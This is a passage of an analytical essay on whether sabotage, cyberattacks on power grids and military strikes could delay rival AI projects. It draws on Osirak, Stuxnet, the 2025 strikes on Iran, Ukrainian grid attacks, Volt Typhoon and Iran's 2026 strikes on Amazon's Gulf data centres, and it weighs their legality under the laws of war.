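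Iraq's response to the raid is the more important part of the dispute. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history of the programme based on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, and forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

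Her claim that no weapons programme existed seems to conflict with Saddam's order of 1979. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* suggests that both could be true because the order had not yet become an organised effort with money and staff. It summarises her account, in which the programme was drifting before the raid and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best".

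Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid on Osirak from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to commonly cited figures from Reiter, quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012). These figures do not isolate the effect of the raid, because Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. But the programme clearly changed direction. Saddam let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins while his scientists worked on enriching uranium in secret, and foreign governments learnt the extent of that work only after the Gulf War.

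Israel therefore eliminated one reactor permanently, but the strike led to a larger Iraqi programme that was much harder to find. Pollack may still be right that the timing worked out, but that depended heavily on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast to separate out the lighter isotope. Thousands of them stood in underground halls at Natanz. The computer worm Stuxnet took over the industrial controls there and ran centrifuges at speeds that damaged them, while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. A chapter published by NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, calls Stuxnet the first targeted cyberattack to do physical damage to highly sensitive infrastructure.

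Morton, in *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, puts the loss at nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. The machines were an old, fragile design that often broke in normal use, so Stuxnet may not have caused every failure. This is one reason Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, could call the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive.

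Barzashka studied the data that IAEA inspectors had collected at Natanz and judged that the 2009 version of the worm was neither very effective nor well timed. The number of working centrifuges kept rising after the attack. Firstpost, an Indian news site, quotes her argument that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun making weapons-grade uranium. Iran had not, so a delay was worth little. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) reports that she also thought Iran might have benefited overall, because the worm exposed weaknesses at the plant that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

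Jon Lindsay, then at the University of California, similarly concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the worm at best slowed enrichment temporarily. An article by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes him and reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

The stockpile might have grown faster without the worm, so its growth does not prove that the worm had no effect. According to press reports in 2012, Obama administration officials believed that the campaign had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. They knew more than outside researchers about what the worm had done, but they also had reason to judge their own operation favourably. The inspectors' data show no interruption close to 18 months long.

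Lindsay argues that a cyber weapon this specialised favours strong states over weak ones, because it takes a lot of expertise and intelligence to build. He also thinks states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working and an open attack would be too dangerous. The worked example in the previous section similarly suggests that deniable sabotage that takes few resources can be worth trying even if it achieves little.

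Iran's first response was also limited. US prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on American banks' websites that began in late 2011, and some analysts see those attacks as retaliation for Stuxnet. Iran took a more serious step after a later act of sabotage, an explosion in April 2021 that cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. It blamed Israel, and within a week it began enriching uranium to 60%, the highest level it had reached and technically close to weapons grade. Iran may have wanted to do this anyway, as a bargaining chip in negotiations with Washington, but its president presented it as an answer to the attack.

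Negotiation removed far more equipment than sabotage did. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave up most of its enriched uranium. Stuxnet may have helped by allowing more time for talks, though sanctions put much more pressure on Iran. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran gradually abandoned the limits it had accepted.

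### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and military commanders, and killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Nine days later American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and an American submarine fired cruise missiles at a nuclear complex near Isfahan. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

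Officials soon gave very different estimates of the result.

| Source | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Hours after the American strikes | Enrichment sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked preliminary report | 24 June | A delay of months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | A delay of many years |
| CIA director John Ratcliffe | 25 June | Key sites destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
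| IAEA director Rafael Grossi | Late June | Some enrichment possible within months |
| Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell | 2 July | A delay of one to two years |

The estimates differed partly because the Trump administration wanted to show that the operation had succeeded, and partly because the leaked report was an early assessment in which its own analysts had low confidence. The officials were also measuring different things. Rebuilding Fordow could take years, while running a few hundred surviving or newly made centrifuges in a small hidden hall could take months. Those centrifuges might be enough to make a bomb if Iran still had its most highly enriched uranium.

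The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began. With further enrichment this would be enough for roughly ten bombs, and it fits in containers that a few vehicles could carry. Grossi later said he believed most of it was still at the bombed sites, but his inspectors could not check. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities, but by November 2025 they had still not been back to Fordow, Natanz or the damaged parts of Isfahan. That month Iran's foreign minister said the country was not enriching uranium anywhere.

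The bombing therefore did much more than Stuxnet to stop enrichment, at least for several months, but it also deprived the outside world of its best source of information about the programme. Nobody can now measure the full delay, because Iran was attacked again in the 2026 war before it had shown how fast it could recover.

The immediate response was also much larger than after Stuxnet. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. No public evidence emerged in the following months that Iran was trying to build a weapon. This counts somewhat against the fear that bombing would lead Iran to build one immediately, though it could have decided to do so in secret.

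### Delay or spur

An attack on a weapons programme adds to the work that remains, but it may also make the government try harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country is eight years from a bomb at its present level of effort, and that an attack adds four years of work. If the effort stays the same, the bomb arrives in twelve years. If the government increases the effort by half, the bomb arrives in eight years, so the attack causes no delay. If the government doubles the effort, the bomb arrives in six years, two years earlier than it would have without the attack.

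More money and staff rarely speed up research proportionally, as Iraq's inefficient programme showed. Still, the calculation explains why Reiter and Pollack disagree so sharply about the air raid. Pollack focuses on the work the raid added, while Reiter focuses on the extra effort Iraq made afterwards and doubts that it had been making much progress before the raid.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. States that have done only a little nuclear research may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and they may not find a foreign supplier willing to help. If a state is halfway to producing its own bomb material, an attack could either slow its programme or speed it up. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its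 officials and scientists have a strong interest in doing so, so an attack may bring the bomb closer. She gave Iran as an example of such a state.

She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the cases fit it only loosely. Syria had a single reactor when Israel destroyed it in 2007, and is not known to have built another. Iraq was also at an early stage in 1981, by her own account, yet it responded with a much larger programme. Iran's programme was the most advanced of the three, but Iran is not known to have rushed to build a bomb after June 2025. A state's fears and its leader's character may matter as much as its level of technology.

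Braut-Hegghammer counted only three discriminate attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011: Vemork, Osirak and the Syrian reactor. Wars then interrupted several programmes, so historians cannot see how they would have ended. The record undermines any confident claim that bombing a programme reliably stops it, but it is too thin to support the claim that bombing usually backfires.

### What carries over to AI

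The comparison with Vemork is closest for AI equipment that few suppliers make. Germany had one source of heavy water, just as the AI industry has one source of the machines that print leading-edge chips. A single data centre is less like Vemork because its owner can usually rent or build capacity elsewhere.

The Osirak reactor stayed in ruins because France would not replace it and Iraq could not build another itself. Natanz recovered from Stuxnet because Iran made its own centrifuges. Similarly, the same bombs would probably do more lasting harm to an AI project that depends on imported chips than to one in a country that makes its own, provided that the exporter refuses to sell more. Export controls can therefore increase the effect of an attack. They also encourage the country they target to develop domestic production, and if that succeeds, later attacks will do less lasting harm.

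The pace of AI progress may also make sabotage more useful against AI than it was against nuclear programmes. A delay of a few months made little difference to a German project that was years from a bomb, but it could determine who leads in AI if progress accelerates as sharply as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

In other ways AI is much harder to sabotage. The commandos could destroy 500 kg of heavy water because it was all in one building. Iran's enriched uranium was harder to eliminate because it was compact and movable. A trained model is harder still, because its owner can copy it. The methods used to train it spread even more easily, through published papers, stolen files and researchers who change jobs. An attack on a data centre could not erase those methods, just as killing nuclear scientists did not erase Iran's knowledge of centrifuges.

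Better algorithms can also make up for lost equipment. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls as methods improve, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb of a given design stays the same. If the compute needed halved each year, a developer that lost half of its chips could reach the same result one year late without replacing any of them. It would still fall behind a rival whose chips were intact.

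An attacker would also face more possible targets in AI than Israel did in Iraq. Israel could destroy Iraq's reactor with eight aircraft because only one reactor mattered. The most dangerous AI work might be at any of several dozen large data centres. An attacker would have to find the right one or hit many of them, and hitting many would mean attacking a large part of another country's economy.

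Commercial demand may be the largest difference between these nuclear programmes and AI data centres. Heavy water was a sideline for Norsk Hydro, whose main product was fertiliser, and its managers helped to persuade the Germans to stop making it. The owner of a bombed data centre has customers waiting for compute and investors willing to pay for more, so it would want to rebuild even if the government had no interest in the site. Only the state funded Iraq's and Iran's programmes.

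However, a government that expected an attack might not leave the rebuilding to companies. Saddam replaced one reactor under inspection with a secret programme that employed thousands. An AI power could similarly take over commercial chips for a state project, close the project to foreign researchers and put the most important machines underground. Data centres are hard to hide, but Iraq's enrichment programme was large too, and foreign governments missed most of it for nearly ten years.

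## Attacks on electricity grids and intrusions into utilities

An attacker can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. The computing equipment at Amazon's Project Rainier draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Most of the lines and substations that deliver this power are outside the site and belong to a utility. They may also serve homes and hospitals, so an attack on them could hurt far more people and provoke stronger retaliation than an attack on the data centre.

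A site that draws hundreds of megawatts takes its power at high voltage and needs large transformers to lower the voltage. These can weigh several hundred tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2024 American buyers commonly waited two to four years for a new one. A utility that loses a transformer can sometimes reroute power or install a spare, but the spare has to match the voltage and layout of the substation.

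When grid power fails, batteries run a data centre's equipment for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators typically store enough fuel for one to three days, after which they depend on deliveries. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a one-gigawatt site running entirely on diesel would need about 6 million litres a day, or some 200 tanker loads.

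### Cyberattacks on power companies

On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says in its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* that the attacks began within half an hour of each other. One of the distributors, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by SANS, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American power companies.

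Staff restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Full recovery took longer because the attackers had also wiped computers and ruined some of the devices that connected substations to the control rooms. When the American investigators reported two months later, all three companies were still working under constraints. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves, so their account relies on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

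SANS and E-ISAC call the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power system the first publicly acknowledged to cause power cuts. They rate the overall effect on the system as low, because the attacks affected only a small share of consumers and ended quickly. The attackers may have spent six months or more inside the networks before causing the power cuts.

A year later, hackers cut power to part of Kyiv. The lost power equalled about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption, according to *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. Operators again switched to manual control and restored power in about 75 minutes. The Slovak security company ESET (2017) analysed malware that could directly operate a substation's switches and circuit breakers, but ESET could not yet confirm that this malware had caused the blackout. Many experts regarded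 the blackout as a large-scale test.

Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* reports that the security company Dragos later reexamined the malware's code and the grid operator's network logs. Dragos concluded that the attackers had meant to damage equipment and keep the power off for weeks or even months. If that is right, the outage lasted only 75 minutes because the attackers made mistakes, and its length is a poor guide to what such an attack could do. Stuxnet had already shown that software can break machines. But the attackers in Kyiv were skilled and still failed, which suggests that lasting damage is hard to achieve this way.

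Other countries might also recover more slowly than Ukraine did. An analyst in Dark Reading's *First Malware Designed Solely for Electric Grids Caused 2016 Ukraine Outage* says American substations are more automated, so staff might find it harder to operate them by hand. He estimates that the same malware could cause an outage of up to two days in the United States. A data centre with full fuel tanks could probably run on its generators for that long.

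In the most serious recent case outside Ukraine, attackers tried on 29 December 2025 to disable more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attack ruined some of the farms' control equipment but caused no power cut. Poland's computer emergency team reported that the farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating, and that the plant kept supplying heat. Polish investigators and private security companies blamed different Russian groups.

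### Missiles and drones against the Ukrainian grid

In October 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine's power system with missiles and drones. A wave of strikes on 23 November disconnected every nuclear plant that Ukraine still controlled and left most of the country without power. Engineers reconnected the plants within about two days, but rolling power cuts continued until February 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity in 2022 and 2023, and damaged about half of its large substations. According to the Ukrainian government, new strikes in the spring of 2024 took out 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand.

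The campaign has since intensified. The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest of the war, and millions of people lost heat and power in freezing weather, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year*. On 3 November 2026, Russian missiles and drones hit power plants, substations and transmission equipment in ten regions. DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, had to stop generating at three of its thermal plants. Singh notes in *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (2026) that damage to the grid also threatens heating and water supplies.

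Repair times for Ukraine's power grid are hard to state because Russian strikes often interrupt the repairs. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reports that repeat strikes are damaging equipment before crews can finish fixing it. Foreign allies have sent transformers and other parts, but suitable spares are scarce because few Western grids use the same voltages as Ukraine's main transmission lines.

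| Attack | Means | Loss | Recovery | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Remote control of substations | Power for about 225,000 customers | Hours for supply, over two months for normal operation | Manual switching, joint inquiry with the United States |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Malware | About a fifth of the city's consumption | About 75 minutes | Manual switching |
| Ukrainian grid since 2022 | Missiles and drones | Much of the country's generating capacity and many substations | Days for partial supply, months or years for equipment | Repairs, imported power, shelters for equipment, strikes on Russian energy sites |
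| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Malware | Contact with over 30 wind and solar farms, but no electricity | No power cut | Tighter cybersecurity rules |

The outages caused by the cyberattacks were brief because the transformers and power lines stayed intact and workers only had to close the switches again. Missiles destroyed the equipment itself but required a war, whereas Russia carried out the cyberattacks of 2015 and 2016 without facing any military response from outside Ukraine. This fits the inequality in the account of MAIM, which favours deniable attacks.

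After four years, missiles have not permanently shut down the Ukrainian grid, but it often delivers power for only part of the day. For an AI company, rationing may be a more realistic danger than a permanent blackout. One large AI site uses as much electricity as a city, and a government short of power might cut off the site to keep homes warm, even if no missile had landed near it.

### Volt Typhoon

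Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

In February 2024, CISA published *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. It confirms that the group broke into the networks of multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases. The American agencies had recently seen signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years, which would date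 the earliest intrusions to about 2019. Bamber and Shelley date the campaign only from mid-2021.

The agencies concluded with high confidence that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt physical services. They inferred this mainly from its behaviour after each break-in. The group did little beyond studying the networks and collecting passwords, whereas a spy would normally look for documents to copy. It returned to the same organisations for years to keep its access current. In some cases it could reach the systems that run physical equipment, which might have allowed it to disrupt server-room cooling or energy and water controls.

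This is good evidence that Volt Typhoon wanted lasting access, but weaker evidence of what China would do with it. Most of the confirmed intrusions were into office networks, and an intruder would still have to get from there to the equipment. CISA reports that in one confirmed case the group reached a control system and could have moved to a second. No public evidence shows that the group has ever cut off anyone's power. American officials fear that it could cut power or close off ports during a conflict to cause panic or slow the US military's response, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*.

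China denies any part in the intrusions. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), endorsed a report by Chinese cybersecurity bodies that described Volt Typhoon as an international ransomware group. The Chinese case relied partly on research by Western companies, including the security company Trellix. John Fokker of Trellix told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the Chinese authorities had used his company's work to support a false conclusion.

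In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the attacks at a December 2024 meeting with American officials and linked them to US support for Taiwan. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, summarised the story along with the government's denial. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025) called the story "complete disinformation". No transcript of the meeting is public, so outsiders cannot determine which account is right.

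China accuses the United States of the same conduct. According to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), the foreign ministry says that the National Security Agency attacked China's National Time Service Center and prepared the means to disrupt it, and complains that Washington has never responded. The charge is plausible, since the United States also has the skill and motive to prepare such attacks, but China has published less evidence for it than American agencies and companies have published about Volt Typhoon.

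Volt Typhoon has remained active since it was exposed. In an operation announced in early 2024, the FBI broke up a network of hacked routers that the group had used to hide its traffic. The group instead relied on a constantly changing chain of hacked devices that it can rebuild in under two minutes, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims, some of them in energy and water. Unnamed sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) say the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

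Other Chinese intrusions into the same kinds of organisation look more like ordinary spying, so a break-in at a power company does not by itself mean that the intruders plan to cut the power. In August 2026, US authorities seized internet domains from a group they call QTFY. The group had targeted utilities and broken into three Energy Department laboratories, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*.

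Geller (2026), in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*, reports that the US government has shifted its strategy from preventing attacks towards recovering from them.

If the American attribution is right, China has prepared in peacetime to sabotage a rival's infrastructure, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect. It has done so despite heavy trade with the United States, though trade may be one reason it has not used its access. But officials link the intrusions to Taiwan, and the earliest probably predate the current AI race. There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon chose any utility because it supplied an AI data centre.

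### Would a power cut stop AI work?

A short power cut would barely delay a model's training. Developers regularly save checkpoints, which record the model and the state of its training, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Failures are routine in large training runs. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly from faulty hardware, but still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

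A power cut delays a training run by the length of the cut, plus the time needed to restart and to redo the work done since the last checkpoint. If restarting takes two hours and each cut wipes out half an hour of work on average (both numbers are invented), a three-hour cut like the one at Kyivoblenergo would delay a 90-day run by 5.5 hours, or about 0.25%.

Repeated cuts are much worse. If the site gets power for one 12-hour stretch each day, it loses 2.5 of those hours, leaving 9.5 for useful work, and the 90-day run takes about 227 days. If the same 12 hours are split into four three-hour stretches, the site loses 2.5 hours of each stretch and does only half an hour of useful work, so the run takes almost three years. Advance warning of each cut would reduce the loss, because the operators could save a checkpoint just beforehand.

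Some sites could keep running on their own power if the grid failed. The Abilene campus has gas turbines with a capacity of about 360 MW, around a third of what the whole site now needs at full load. SpaceXAI also uses gas turbines to power its data centres in and around Memphis. But turbines need a steady supply of gas, and the gas network partly runs on electricity. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, gas shortages and power cuts made each other worse.

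The owner could also move the work to another site. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters is roughly 15 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can copy in about 20 minutes. Finding enough free chips is harder because other large sites are usually busy. A company that serves users from several regions could shift them to unaffected sites, though it might have to slow the service or limit its use.

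These estimates rest on ordinary failures and arithmetic, because no state is publicly known to have cut off electricity to halt a major training run. Ukraine has no AI data centre on the scale of Abilene, so its experience shows how grids recover but not how AI developers would cope. Companies rarely disclose how much fuel they store or how quickly they could restart a large run at another site.

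## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran in February, and Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, calls the data-centre strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that rent out computing and storage on the largest scale.

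All three were general cloud sites, which ran apps, payment systems and databases for many customers. There are no known reports that the strikes interrupted the training of an AI model, and the region's largest AI project, Stargate UAE, was still under construction. The strikes are therefore better evidence of how data centres fail and how long repairs take than of how an attack would affect AI research.

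### Two zones on one day

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at first reported only that "objects" had struck one of its UAE sites and started a fire. According to 404 Media, the fire department then shut off the power, including the generators. A day and a half later, AWS wrote on its status page that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another drone had hit "in close proximity" to a facility in Bahrain (quoted in w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*, 2026).

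AWS timed the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia place the strikes before sunrise, probably because they mistook Pacific time for local time. Their commentary is otherwise one of the more careful accounts of the attack.

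AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so a customer who runs a service in two zones can keep it running if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region, and the Bahrain region lost one zone.

This design works well when zones fail independently. Suppose each zone is down 1% of the time, an invented figure far worse than real ones. With three independent zones, at least two would be down together for only about 2.6 hours a year. An attack on several zones at once gives the failures a common cause, so the calculation no longer applies.

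The failures quickly affected companies that few users would associate with Amazon. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three large banks, Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank.

### What Amazon could not restore

AWS warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged", as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The company advised customers to move their work to other regions. Most customers in Bahrain had done so by April, when a second zone there failed and the whole region went offline.

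At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted. It had stopped billing customers there and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore any data that customers had left in the Bahrain region, or had stored only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS said that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", in a notice quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes this as permanent data loss in both countries.

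AWS was still replacing damaged equipment and trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones. It promised an update on the UAE within months and one on Bahrain in early 2027. More than half a year after the first strikes, one region was closed and the other was only partly working. Ukraine's power companies, by contrast, had restored supply within hours of the cyberattacks on them.

Customers with copies of their data elsewhere fared much better. AWS said that most of its UAE customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that they could still reach. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers were responsible for their own backups. A company that kept copies in two UAE zones was still exposed, because both were within range of the same drones.

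Data localisation laws, which require data to stay on servers inside the country, can prevent a bank from keeping a backup copy abroad. Jarnecki and Sylvia argue that the strikes weaken the case for these laws. They cite Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, and Estonia's "data embassy", a store of government data in another country. They also see a problem with relying on American cloud companies to keep data safe abroad, since Iran singles those companies out. If the world divides into blocs, each country will be willing to keep copies in fewer places.

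### The missile claims of July

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed on 8 July. On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), a branch of Iran's armed forces, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. According to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*, the Guards called the attack a response to American air strikes on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which Iran was still building. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain immediately commented, and Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody could independently verify the claim.

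Three days later the Guards claimed to have destroyed the site's remaining building, the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos reported in *IRGC Hancurkan Sisa Pusat Data Amazon di Bahrain*. The second claim suggests that the first was exaggerated.

| Attack | Iran's account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, 1 March | An attempt to find out how such sites help enemy forces | Drones directly struck two facilities |
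| Bahrain, 1 March | A deliberate strike on a site that served the US military | A drone hit close to one facility and damaged it |
| Bahrain, 21 July | Cruise missiles destroyed the central data infrastructure | No immediate comment |
| Bahrain, 24 July | A further strike destroyed the remaining building | No immediate comment |

Some later reports, including Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, treat the July missile strike as fact but give no confirmation from Amazon. If the missiles did hit, they may have ended any hope of repairing the region, but they could not have interrupted a working service because the region had been offline since April.

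It is also unclear whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site in March. Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites, because its drones had been hitting other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is large. They attribute the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, but the Guards say they meant to hit the site. A strike that narrowly missed the data centre would look the same as one aimed at something next door, and Bahrain, a small country that hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, had many other possible targets. By July it was clear what the Guards wanted to hit, or at least what they wanted people to think they had hit.

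### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks on civilian objects. The usual definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most governments regard this definition as binding on everyone.

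A data centre that an army owns and runs would normally be a lawful target. A commercial one is a civilian object unless armed forces use it or plan to. It then becomes a dual-use facility, serving both civilian and military users, and can be a lawful target even if most of its customers are civilians. However, the military use has to matter to operations, as running a battlefield map would and storing an army's old invoices almost certainly would not.

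An attacker must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under the protocol, if doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian. Jarnecki and Sylvia explain that verification is difficult with cloud computing because the large providers do not publish lists of their customers or disclose where each one's work runs, and the work can move between buildings without any outward sign.

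The protocol prohibits disproportionate attacks, even on lawful targets. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Jarnecki and Sylvia state the rule slightly more strictly, requiring the military benefit to exceed the civilian harm. The protocol gives no common unit for measuring harm and advantage, and a court would judge the attacker on what it could reasonably have known beforehand.

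Jarnecki and Sylvia would count outages, lost data and the effects on other essential services as civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about lost data, since some hold that data is not legally an "object" and so its loss does not count as damage to an object. Few would ignore deaths caused by a hospital losing its patients' records.

The case for attacking a shared data centre is weaker because armed forces that use it can, like other customers, restart their work in another region. If they have prepared for this, the attack may delay them by only a few hours, while a small company without a remote backup loses its records for good. The strike could still be valuable if the attacker was about to launch an offensive, when a few hours can matter, or if the military system depended on local hardware. Otherwise it will often do more lasting harm to civilians than to the military.

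RUSI also reports that the United States and Israel have attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran, including digital infrastructure, by physical and cyber means, but it names no data centres. The same tests apply to those attacks, and a violation by one side would not excuse a violation by the other.

### Did the sites serve the American military?

According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, Iran considers any facility that the US military can use for attacks on Iranian territory a lawful target. AWS is one of four companies in the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and the Guards said in July that the Bahrain region was part of it. AWS also hosts the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to help find targets. The company declined to comment when the Guards first claimed that the Bahrain site handled American military work.

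Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that the strikes may have affected contractors' data and other data not used in operations, but that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud work in the United States. A contract with Amazon does not show what ran in a particular building in the Gulf, and the kind of data Gorman describes would probably not make an effective contribution to military action.

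Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. The Guards' explanation to Iranian state media supports this view. They said the attacks were meant to identify what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces, which an attacker is supposed to establish before striking.

On the public evidence, Iran's legal case for the March strikes is weak. Secret intelligence about military work at the sites would strengthen it, but the Guards have not published any. The case for the July strikes is weaker still, because whether a site is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time. Even if the Bahrain region had once served American forces, by July it had not worked for three months, and AWS had been telling customers to leave since March.

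Jarnecki and Sylvia suggest that Iran may have had other reasons to attack. It may have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest, hurt American technology companies whose shares drive the US stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war by leaving them unable to pay for things. These motives are plausible and help to explain why Iran would attack without knowing what the servers were doing. Under the usual reading of the law, though, economic harm and public alarm do not count as military advantages.

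### Target lists and later threats

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that a notice from the Guards in March covered organisations in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology and AI companies, including Cisco, HP and Intel.

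In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a project built specifically for AI. They released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of what they said was the project's site. The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war.

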